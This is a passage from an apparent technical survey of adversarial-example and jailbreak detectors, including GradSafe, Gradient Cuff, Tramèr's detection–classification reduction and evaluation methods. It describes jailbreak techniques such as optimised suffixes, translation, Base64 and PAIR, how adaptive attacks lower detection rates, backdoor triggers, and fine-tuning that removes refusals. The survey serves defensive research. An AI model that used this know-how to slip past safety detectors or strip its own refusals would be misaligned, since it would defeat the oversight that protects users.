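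Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out a more demanding way to evaluate such detectors. Their attacks include suffixes optimised with gradients, requests split into harmless-looking pieces, translations into other languages and conversations that gradually turn harmful. They also measure the added delay, the extra memory and the false alarms on ordinary prompts. They class GradSafe as a static method that works during the model's processing and needs access to its weights, so the developer of a closed model could run it, but a customer who uses the model only through an online service could not.

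The other practical drawback is that these tests need a backward pass. The gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion entries, or about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Selecting slices reduces what the defender has to store and compare, but the error signal still has to travel back through the network. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, count GradSafe among the detectors that add computation by using internal signals. They instead have a model grade the prompt from 0 to 9 and use the logits of the ten digits as the score, which takes only forward passes.

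GradSafe's results also come from a single model family, Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The one comparison within that family shows that detection depends heavily on the model's weights. When Xie and colleagues replaced the chat model with the original Llama 2, before its safety training, the AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, because the original model had never learned the refusals that the gradient would undo.

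The GradSafe paper also proposes using the method to screen fine-tuning data, because a few unsafe examples in a customer's data can remove a model's safety training. The screening has to happen before the fine-tuning. Once fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, its gradients probably resemble those of the original Llama 2, and a detector that relies on them would lose most of its ability to recognise unsafe prompts just when the model has become willing to answer them.

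## Tests on the input gradient and the distance to the decision boundary

As with weight gradients, detectors can use the input gradient because many attacks stop just past a decision boundary, where a tiny change to the image changes the output a lot. A detector can measure how sharply the output changes near the input, compare the gradients for different classes, or look for the boundary by attacking the input again.

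### Slope and confidence on a one-dimensional curve

Suppose a classifier has a single input x and gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ˣ). The slope of p is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at the decision boundary, x = 0, and falls towards zero on both sides. An attacker starts with a genuine member of class 0 at x = −1 and moves it to the right.

| Position | Probability of class 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
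| −1, the genuine input | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 0.1, just past the boundary | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| 1, well past the boundary | 0.982 | 0.071 |
| 2, further still | 0.9997 | 0.001 |

A detector that rejects slopes above 0.5 catches the attack that stops at x = 0.1 but accepts the inputs at x = 1 and x = 2. The slope at x = 1 is the same as at the genuine input, and the slope at x = 2 is much smaller. To evade the detector, the attacker has to move the input to x = 0.44, a distance of 1.44 instead of slightly more than 1. The detector also rejects every genuine input between −0.44 and 0.44.

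The gradient of the loss is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) estimate this distance as (L₀ − L(x)) / ‖∇ₓL(x)‖, where L₀ is the smallest loss at which the network gets the image wrong. For the genuine input at −1, L₀ is 0.693, the loss is 0.018 and its gradient is 0.072, so the estimate is 9.4, but the true distance is 1. The estimate is too large because the formula assumes a constant gradient, while the actual gradient grows as the input approaches the boundary.

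### The gradient-norm rule

Finlay and colleagues expected attacks that follow the gradient to end up where the loss is steep. Computing the loss requires the true label, so their detector uses the gradients of the network's outputs instead. It rejects an image if the length of the longest gradient is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10 they chose a threshold of 2.45 to get a false-positive rate of 5%, and the detector rejected 6% of clean test images.

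They tested it on three static attacks and one adaptive attack. The Boundary attack uses only the labels that the network returns.

| | PGD | Boundary attack | CW | Evasive CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 96% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Median L2 distance | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

All of these attacks stopped once the network misclassified the image, like the input at 0.1 on the curve, so the static attacks were close to the best case for the detector. The evasive attack added a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, and 78% of its images escaped detection. Finlay and colleagues point out that the median distortion rose from 0.31, the figure for PGD, to 0.81, which is 2.4 times the median for ordinary CW. Evading the detector required a larger distortion, but 0.81 is still only about half the L2 distance produced by changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255.

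It isn't clear which network they used. Their undefended network had a median adversarial distance of only 0.09, so the 0.31 suggests that they used one trained to have small gradients. The best match is a network with a median of 0.31, but its longest gradient on any test image was 2.14, so a threshold of 2.45 would not have rejected any clean images. The rule may work less well on an ordinary network, whose gradients on clean images are longer.

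Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCheck*, measure how much the predicted class's score changes when a hidden layer's outputs change, which they call the local gradient. In place of attacked images, they train their detector on clean images with enough random noise added to make the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images had local gradients up to a thousand times as large as those of clean images.

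The size of that gap is puzzling, because the definition uses the logit, the score before softmax. Chen and colleagues' example layer is normally the last one before the output layer, and the gradient of a logit there is a row of output weights, which is the same for every image with the same predicted class. They probably used the probability after softmax, in which case much of the gap could come from differences in confidence.

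### Adding noise and counting steps to the boundary

A detector can measure the distance to the boundary more directly by attacking the input and counting the steps until its label changes. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combine this with a test of how well the prediction resists noise. They reject an input if it fails any of three tests:

1. Add Gaussian noise and add up the changes in the class probabilities. A large total is suspicious.
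2. Run PGD towards another class and count the steps needed to reach it. A large number is suspicious.
3. Run PGD away from the predicted class and count the steps needed to leave it. Again, a large number is suspicious.

A genuine photograph should pass all three tests, although the noise test favours inputs far from the boundary and the other two favour inputs close to it. These requirements conflict in one dimension, but an image with many pixels can meet both because random noise hardly moves it in any one direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, has a total length of about 39 but typically moves the image only 0.1 towards or away from a flat boundary. This noise would almost never push a genuine image across a boundary 0.5 away, while PGD would move the image straight to it. An adversarial image that had stopped 0.05 past the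 boundary would cross back about 31% of the time.

An attacker can pass the noise test by pushing the image further into the wrong class, and the step counts are meant to catch this. They couldn't do so if there were only one flat boundary, because the detector would then have the same blind spot that NeuralFP has with linear classifiers. The detector therefore depends on a deep network having differently shaped regions around genuine and adversarial images. Yu and colleagues argue that genuine images lie close to the boundaries of all the wrong classes, and that an attacker will struggle to make an adversarial image that does the same and also passes the noise test.

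The detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of CW images at a false-positive rate of 5% in a static attack on ImageNet with a pixel limit of 0.03. The researchers then designed an adaptive attack with an extra loss term for each test. A step count has no useful gradient, so the attack favoured images whose label would change after a single step. They also raised the pixel limit to 0.1, which often causes visible distortion.

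In the worst case, the detector caught 49% of these images at a false-positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at 10%. Even 49% is low for a detector that rejects a fifth of clean images. Feature Squeezing, an older detector that checks whether simplifying an image changes the prediction, caught almost none. The newer detector also took about five seconds to check a genuine image, most of it for the third test.

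Yu and colleagues interpreted the results as evidence that the tests work against each other. When PGD used a small learning rate on ImageNet, the noise test caught 58.5% of attacks and the targeted step count caught 20.5%. With a learning rate ten times larger, the figures were 6.6% and 72.4%. However, changing the learning rate on CIFAR-10 lowered the whole detector's detection rate from 96.6% to 18.7% at 10% false positives. When the result depends so heavily on one attack setting, a better attack probably exists. Other researchers later defeated this detector in a 2020 study of thirteen defences.

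### Comparing the gradients for different classes

High confidence shortens the input gradient but doesn't necessarily change its direction. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) use only the direction in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*. They compute the input gradient of the loss once for every possible label, keep only the sign of each entry, and calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of the resulting sign vectors.

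On clean images, the gradients for the classes the network did not predict tend to point the same way. The cross-entropy formula helps explain this. If the network is almost certain of class c, the gradient for another class i is approximately ∇z_c − ∇zᵢ, where z is a logit. These gradients all share the term ∇z_c, so they point in similar directions when that term is large.

Suppose a network with two inputs and three classes is almost certain of class 1, and its logit gradients are (3, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Before the method reduces them to signs, the loss gradients for classes 2 and 3 are (4, −1) and (4, 1), and their cosine is 0.88. If the first logit gradient is (0, 0) instead, the loss gradients become (1, −1) and (1, 1), and their cosine is 0, although the network could be just as confident.

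The detector computes the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and energy of the cosines, once for pairs that include the predicted class and once for all other pairs. Schwinn and colleagues train an outlier detector on these ten statistics using only clean images. The table shows the percentage of attacks detected at 5% false positives by this method and by a threshold on the classifier's confidence. B&B is an attack that ends at the decision boundary. The last dataset contains recordings of heartbeats.

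| Dataset | PGD: confidence | PGD: gradient directions | B&B: confidence | B&B: gradient directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 80.7 | 98.1 |
| UCR ECG | 0.5 | 96.7 | 1.5 | 75.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the confidence threshold catches almost every attack that stops at the boundary but none of the PGD attacks, which continue for 70 steps. Gradient directions catch both about equally well, which is their clearest advantage over a slope threshold.

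The method runs a backward pass for every class, but a defender can skip most of them. On CIFAR-100, using only the five most likely classes lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.977.

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked the detector with a version of PGD designed to align the gradients of the classes the network does not predict. Detection fell to between 70% and 72% on the three image datasets. But the attack fooled the classifier on only 1,354 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas ordinary PGD fooled it on all of them. If the detection rate covers only those 1,354, about 410 images fooled both the classifier and the detector.

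That could mean that aligning the gradients conflicts with causing a mistake, or that the attack searched badly. The attack gave alignment a fixed weight of 0.8 and causing a mistake a weight of 0.2. An attacker could instead start from an image that already fools the classifier and then work on the gradients. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that their attack's gradients may have been unreliable and invite others to design better attacks.

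### Adversarial gradient directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, compare the input with two other images. One is a copy with random changes to at most three pixels. The other is the most similar image in a reference collection that the network assigns to the same class. The detector then works as follows:

1. Take the four classes that the network considers most likely for the input.
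2. For each class, apply one small FGSM step to all three images and record how the activations in a late layer change. The direction of that change is the adversarial gradient direction.
3. Calculate the similarity between the directions for each pair of images.
4. Give the similarities to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which decides whether the input is adversarial.

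The step should change the network's activations in much the same way for a genuine toucan image, a slightly altered copy of it and another genuine toucan image. For an attacked goldfish image that the network labels "toucan", the changes may differ from those for its own altered copy and for a genuine toucan image. The comparison with a reference image resembles the neuron-subset fingerprints, except that it uses changes in the activations instead of the activations themselves.

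The mean AUROC over five attacks was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet, with two networks for each dataset. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW, the Boundary attack and ADef, which deforms the image. For these averages, Wu and colleagues trained the random forest on the same attack they tested it on. When they trained it on FGSM alone, the mean for the other four attacks was still about 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet. The weakest result was 0.837, for CW on one of the ImageNet networks.

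The detector did much worse against an attacker who knew about it. Wu and colleagues adapted PGD to raise all the similarities while changing the label, with a pixel limit of 0.1. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the AUROC was 0.641 or 0.625, depending on the attack's learning rate. The attack also fooled the classifier less often, on 53.5% and 60.3% of images. A test that used only random noise had an AUROC of 0.53, so gradient directions helped, but 0.64 is too low for the detector to be much use on its own.

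### Inputs that carry a backdoor trigger

None of these image experiments included a model with a backdoor, but the small logistic model from the first section shows how the tests could give different results. The trigger makes that model's gradient nearly zero, so a slope threshold would accept the triggered input. But the distance to the boundary is 0.14 for the clean input and 0.75 for the triggered one. A detector that counts steps might therefore flag the triggered input as unusually hard to move out of its class. An attacker who trains the backdoor could probably avoid this by making the network's response to the trigger less extreme.

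### Gradient Cuff: the slope of a model's refusals

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so they may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) use this in *Gradient Cuff* to detect jailbreak prompts. They define the refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse, and estimate it by sampling N answers and counting how many contain a typical refusal phrase, such as an apology for being unable to help.

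The detector has two steps:

1. Reject the prompt if the estimated refusal loss is below 0.5, meaning that the model refused more than half the time.
2. Otherwise, estimate how steeply the refusal loss changes near the prompt, and reject the prompt if the slope is above a threshold.

For the second step, the detector makes P altered copies of the prompt. A model represents each word or word piece as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the detector adds the same small random vector to every embedding in a copy. The estimated gradient is

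g = Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ

where f is the estimated refusal loss, uᵢ is the i-th random vector and μ is 0.02. Unlike GradSafe, this needs no backward pass. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost at right angles to each other, so the length of g mainly reflects how much the refusal rate differs between the prompt and its copies. A successful jailbreak may stop the model from refusing the exact prompt, while slightly altered copies bring some refusals back. The test is therefore close to the noise test for images.

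Both steps work only if the model sometimes refuses. If someone has altered the weights so that the model never refuses, the refusal loss is 1 for every prompt and the estimated gradient is 0, so every prompt passes.

Hu and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. They took 100 harmful requests and disguised them with six kinds of jailbreak, including optimised suffixes, rewriting by another language model, translation and Base64 encoding. They set the second threshold using harmless prompts from real users, with a target false-positive rate of 1% or 5%, and measured the actual rate on 100 other such prompts.

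| Model and version of the test | Harmless prompts rejected | Jailbreak prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, first step only | 1.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 2, both steps, 1% target | 1.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 2, both steps, 5% target | 2.2% | 88.3% |
| Vicuna, first step only | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Vicuna, both steps, 1% target | 1.0% | 53.6% |
| Vicuna, both steps, 5% target | 3.4% | 74.3% |

The gradient step helps most on Vicuna, which refuses less often to begin with. At the 5% target, the detector still misses about a quarter of the jailbreaks on that model. The false-positive rates are rough estimates because they come from only 100 harmless prompts.

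The main drawback is that the detector needs up to N(P + 1) answers per prompt, or 110 with the tested setting of N = P = 10. It can stop after ten if the first step rejects the prompt, but harmless prompts normally pass that step and need all 110. Hu and colleagues reduce the delay by generating answers in parallel, and report that ten times as many answers can take only 1.3 times as long. Without repeated sampling, Llama Guard 2 did about as well as Gradient Cuff on the jailbreaks for Vicuna, catching 77.3% with 4.0% false positives, but it did worse on those for Llama 2, catching 76.0%.

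Hu and colleagues also adapted three of the jailbreak methods to take Gradient Cuff into account. Most of the results hardly changed, but the share of PAIR's prompts that Gradient Cuff caught on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt based on the target model's answers. PAIR doesn't need access to the target model's weights, so far more people can use this attack than one that computes gradients.

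## Detectors facing an attacker who knows them

Most of the detectors described so far did well until someone designed an attack against them. For example, NeuralFP's AUROC fell to about 0.5 when its inventors designed one. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and found that none withstood a white-box attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that tailored attacks also defeated all thirteen newer defences it examined.

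In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) gives a general reason to expect detectors to fail against attackers who know them. He proves that one could turn a detector that resists every attack up to some size into a classifier that resists attacks half that size, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. Robust classifiers are hard to build, and researchers have measured the best ones carefully. A detector's results are therefore suspicious if they imply a classifier much more robust than any that exists.

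### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either returns a class or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image, up to distance ε, if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject inputs, so its robust accuracy is the share of images for which it classifies every version within ε correctly.

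Suppose a system is robust up to ε on some image. To build a classifier from it, search all the points within ε/2 of the received input for one that the detector accepts, and return that point's class. If an attacker has moved a clean original x, of class y, by at most ε/2 to x̂, the answer is always y:

1. The original x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it. The search therefore has at least one point to find.
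2. Any point x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x.
3. The system gives class y to every point it accepts within ε of x, so x′ has class y.

This holds for each image separately, so if the detector is robust up to ε on 75% of images, the classifier is robust up to ε/2 on at least 75%.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Put a clean goldfish image at 0 and let ε be 2. The detector accepts points up to 0.4 as goldfish, rejects everything from there to 2, and accepts points beyond 2 as toucans. If the attacker moves the image to 1, the detector rejects it, but the search covers 0 to 2 and the only accepted points there are goldfish. If the attacker moves the image to 1.2, the search covers 0.2 to 2.2 and may find a toucan. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct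 half as many errors as they can detect.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong class. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give this point the right class because it is robust around x, and the wrong class because the detector accepted x̂, which is a contradiction. The detector also rejects clean images that lie too close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean images can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

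### Checking published claims

In 2019, Miller and colleagues published a detector with results that correspond to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% on CIFAR-10, for attacks up to an L2 distance of 2.9. By the reduction, someone could use it to build a classifier that gets at least 75% of images right under every attack up to a distance of 1.45. When Tramèr made the comparison, the best classifier reached 30% at that distance. Robust classifiers have improved since then, but RobustBench, the main public ranking, has no current figure for 1.45 because it tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at an L2 limit of 0.5.

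Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr calculates a lower bound on it by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed, and the classifier's error rate on clean images. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a 20% false-positive rate, 19% of attacks missed and 5% classification error on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 4, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The true figure could be higher, since one image can count towards more than one kind of error.

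The table includes several detectors from earlier sections. For each one, it compares the detector's implied robust accuracy at ε with that of the best available classifier at ε/2.

| Detector | Dataset and limit ε | Detector at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
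| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The claimed results for 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr surveyed imply a classifier more robust than the best one available. He describes the implied classifiers as far more robust, which is true of most of them, but the one implied by Yu and colleagues' detector is better by only two percentage points. The evaluation of that detector included a fairly strong adaptive attack and reported poor results, so its claim was already modest.

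Raghuram and colleagues also used adaptive attacks, yet their figures imply a classifier with more than five times the best robust accuracy, probably because the attacks were too weak. On MNIST, their limit of 8.9 was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker could often replace the image with a genuine one from another class, which no detector should reject.

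Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. The detector by Roth and colleagues passes because it implies nothing implausible, but stronger attacks broke it.

### What the reduction leaves open

The classifier in the proof would be extremely slow because it has to search a space with thousands of dimensions. Trying just three values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would mean checking about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ combinations. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, even if the equivalent classifier is never practical.

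Tramèr argues that a robust classifier would be surprising even if it were slow, because lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computation. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but extending that to new images is difficult. The reduction uses no extra training data and does its computation only when the input arrives. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation could produce a much more robust classifier from the same data, so his argument casts doubt on the 12 claims without disproving them.

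Results for certified defences fit the theory closely. A certified defence comes with a proof, for each image it covers, that no attack within the limit can succeed. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison has a robust accuracy of 39% at a limit of 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255. With both limits doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%. Because these figures are proven, weak attacks can't have inflated them. They suggest that letting a system reject inputs roughly doubles the size of attack it can withstand.

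The theorem also can't be used against a claim limited to static attacks. Tramèr treated results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, because many papers present them that way. But a paper that claims only to catch ordinary PGD makes no promise about every point within ε, which the proof requires. GradID's detection rates are limited in this way, since its inventors left adaptive attacks to future work. An AUROC alone isn't enough for the calculation either, because it doesn't fix a false-positive rate and a miss rate.

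The theorem also doesn't cover patches and other large, local changes. A patch is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof requires. Many backdoor triggers are such patches, so the theorem doesn't limit how well a detector could do against them.

#### Secret keys and random draws

NeuralFP's secret fingerprints and the random groups of neurons proposed by Fisher and colleagues are meant to stop an attacker from knowing exactly which test the detector will run on an image. Tramèr notes that his results extend to randomised systems, and with a small change his proof also covers systems with a secret key.

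Suppose that more than half of the possible keys lead the system to classify a clean image correctly and that, for any altered version within ε, no more than half lead it to accept a wrong class. The slow classifier now searches within ε/2 of its input for a point that more than half of the keys accept as the same class, and returns that class. If the input is within ε/2 of the clean image, such a point exists, because the clean image is one. Any point the search finds is then within ε of the clean image, where no wrong class is accepted under more than half of the keys, so the returned class is correct.

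A key therefore doesn't get around the reduction if the defender claims that every altered image would fail under most keys. The defender could make the weaker claim that altered images that pass under most keys exist but are too hard to find. The theorem allows this, because its proof assumes an unlimited search. But the defender would then need evidence that no practical search works, and a few failed attacks don't provide it.

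### Counting an image as caught only if every attack fails

Papers usually report a separate detection rate for each attack, but an attacker needs only one altered image to get through. If a detector catches 95% of the images from each of four attacks, it may catch all four versions of as few as 80% of the images. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) propose running many attacks on each test image, discarding the versions that don't fool the classifier, and counting the image as detected only if the detector catches every version that remains. They still calculate the false-positive rate on clean images.

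Attacks differ in what they maximise as well as in how they search. Most raise the usual cross-entropy loss, which tends to push an image well into another class. Granese and colleagues add three other objectives. Two measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the clean image, and the third, Gini impurity, is highest when the classifier is least sure. In a small experiment with points in a plane, they trained one detector on cross-entropy attacks and another on Gini attacks. When they tested each detector on the other attack, accuracy fell from 71% to 62% for the first and from 87% to 63% for the second.

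They then tested five detectors on photographs and digits. LID, Feature Squeezing, and a combination of kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty had appeared in earlier comparisons. NSS uses statistical regularities of natural photographs that an attack tends to disturb, and MagNet checks how well a network trained on clean images can reconstruct the input. The table averages results over groups of attacks that use different distances. "False positives" is the share of clean images rejected when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attacked ones.

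| Detector | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: false positives | MNIST: AUROC | MNIST: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.718 | 66.1% | 0.907 | 29.3% |
| LID | 0.640 | 81.8% | 0.854 | 41.1% |
| Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty | 0.530 | 95.2% | 0.515 | 93.9% |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.664 | 73.6% | 0.728 | 71.3% |
| MagNet | 0.646 | 69.7% | 0.934 | 29.8% |

Even the best detector on CIFAR-10 would have to reject two thirds of clean images to catch 95% of attacked ones. LID's AUROC is 0.640, far below the 0.82 to 1.00 it reached on CIFAR-10 in the comparisons with NeuralFP and GraN.

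Only part of this drop comes from the stricter rule. LID, NSS and the kernel-density detector need attacked images for training, and Granese and colleagues trained all three on a single attack, PGD with an L-infinity limit of about 8/255. Even when they tested LID with cross-entropy attacks alone, its average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.76 for the three distances. It was therefore already doing badly on attacks unlike the one it was trained on.

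For Feature Squeezing, which needs no attacked images, the choice of objective mattered more. Against attacks limited by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, its AUROC was 0.928 with cross-entropy, 0.735 with Gini impurity, and 0.754 under the combined rule. The combined score is slightly higher than the Gini score because the combined test also includes images on which the Gini attack failed to fool the classifier but another attack succeeded.

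None of these attacks uses information about the detector, as Granese and colleagues acknowledge. However, the rule resembles the offline rehearsal that Fisher and colleagues describe, but limits the attacker to a fixed list of attacks on each image. The results show that even this simple rehearsal would defeat all five detectors on CIFAR-10. An attack that searches for images the detector accepts could succeed more often, so a good score under this rule would not be enough to call a detector robust.

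### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

When an attack fails, either there is nothing to find or the search is too weak to find it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the search by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds them. For each test image, they do the following:

1. Sample some altered versions well inside the distance limit and others exactly at the limit.
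2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and record the activations that enter the last layer for each version.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the versions well inside the limit, and one for those at the limit. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every version at the limit is now an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also run a random search with about the same number of tries. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

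Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted examples. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything near the starting image. In the inverted version, the detector rejects the planted examples and the test reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack must find an image that the original detector would have rejected. An attack can pass both versions only if it responds to the detector.

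Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them detectors, and 11 failed. Nobody had yet broken two of those 11 defences, so the test gave a reason to look at them more closely:

- Yang and colleagues had attacked their detector only by attacking the classifier. This attack succeeded on 26% of images in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also matched the activations of an image the detector accepts. It scored 99% on the test and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%.
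- Sarkar and colleagues had proposed a robust classifier. Their attack found planted examples for just 4% of images because a programming error let the network's behaviour change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and allowed more steps, robust accuracy fell from about 60% to at most 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly but received the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because its modified classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded on more than 75% of images.

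Four attacks that had broken the defences they targeted also failed the test. A failed test therefore means that a better attack probably exists, even if the current one is already effective. The test also assumes that the classifier's last layer is linear, so a defence with a different design needs its own version of the test.

### What the 2026 proof of detection covers

Kaul and colleagues try to prove that attacked images must be detectable. Their detector uses secret bits to round pixel values to primes. With two decimal digits, for example, 0.38 becomes 38, which is between the primes 37 and 41, and the secret bit determines whether the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

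The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours among clean images twice, once using the classifier's representation and once using the rounded images. It then uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to measure how differently the two sets of neighbours are arranged. To compute this distance, it matches the points of one set to those of the other so that the distances between pairs of points agree as closely as possible. The squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the average squared disagreement that remains, and it should differ between genuine and attacked images.

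Kaul and colleagues prove an upper bound for clean images and a lower bound for attacked ones:

clean: GW² ≤ 4(1 − 1/K)(U₁ + U₂)²

attacked: GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ) · max(0, γ − D)²

Here K is the number of neighbours, and U₁ and U₂ limit how far a clean image's neighbours lie from it in the two spaces. For the attacked image, the proof splits its neighbours in the classifier's representation into a near group and a far group. The far group contains a share θ of these neighbours, and γ is the gap between the groups. D is the largest distance between any two of the attacked image's neighbours among the rounded images. Both bounds hold with high probability under the paper's assumptions. If the lower bound for attacked images is above the upper bound for clean ones, a threshold between them separates the two kinds. The paper also covers the reverse case, in which clean images have the larger values.

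The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bounds separate. With K = 10, θ = 1/2 and U₁ + U₂ = 1, the clean bound is 3.6 and the attacked bound is 0.5(γ − D)², so they separate only if γ − D is greater than about 2.7. An attacker who moves an image into the middle of a cluster of genuine toucans may leave it with neighbours at similar distances and almost no gap. The lower bound is then 0, and the formal statement defines the margin as zero whenever the bounds overlap. The theorem therefore proves that detection works if an attack leaves a large enough gap, which the attacker can try to avoid.

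Kaul and colleagues also state that the margin grows with the square of the attack's size. Their assumption for this sets an upper limit on how far attacks move the classifier's representation on average. That doesn't guarantee that every attack moves the representation far enough to be noticed, and because the limit applies only to the average, it doesn't restrict an attacker who looks for the worst case. Another bound in the paper, which estimates γ from the clean image, gets weaker as the attack gets larger. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on explicit assumptions and describe only local geometry.

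The proofs also cover only part of the detector used in the experiments. They concern an image's nearest neighbours, while the detector also compares the image with a fixed set of cluster centres and gives all the measurements to a trained classifier. Kaul and colleagues report accuracy of about 65% to 83% with either the nearest neighbours or the cluster centres alone, and 97% to 98% with both.

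#### The attacker without the secret bits

The strongest attacker in the experiments knew the detector's design but not the secret bits. Kaul and colleagues call this a white-box attack, though it is grey-box in the terms used here. The attacker tried to reduce the mismatch between the two spaces while averaging over the possible bits. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on three sets of small images.

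The secret bits may protect very little. With four decimal digits, a setting the paper uses in several examples, the largest gap between neighbouring primes is 36. Rounding therefore changes a pixel value by at most about 0.0036, which is less than one step on a 256-level brightness scale, so an attacker without the secret bits still knows the rounded image almost exactly. Rounding also wouldn't remove an attack of 8/255, which is nearly nine times as large as that change. Much of the detector's success may come from comparing the classifier's representation with the ordinary pixels, and an experiment without the rounding could test this.

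Kaul and colleagues don't cite Tramèr's reduction, but it is relevant to their work. Under the reduction, a proof that their detector catches every attack up to 8/255 on most images would also give a slow classifier with a guarantee at 4/255, even though the detector uses secret bits. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% at 4/255. Kaul and colleagues' theorem is conditional, so it doesn't imply an improvement on that result.

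The same calculation can be applied to the experimental results. Suppose the attacks were limited to 8/255, half of the test images were clean, and the classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. The detector's accuracy of 97.9% against static AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 would then correspond to a robust accuracy of about 91%, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255. That would be implausible as a claim about all attacks. If the 84% to 90% under adaptive attack is also an accuracy, it corresponds to a robust accuracy of 63% to 75%, which is below 79%, so the reduction gives no reason to doubt it. A better search for attacks might still lower the figure, and planted examples of the kind that Zimmermann and colleagues use could help to test this.

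## Changing the weights to test an input

A weight gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the weights. A defender can also make a larger change, run the same input through the altered network and check whether the output changes. Model mutation testing flags an image if its label changes too easily, while IBD-PSC flags an image if the network stays confident in its answer after a change that should lower its confidence. A related method for language models examines a change that fine-tuning has already made to the weights.

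### Model mutation testing

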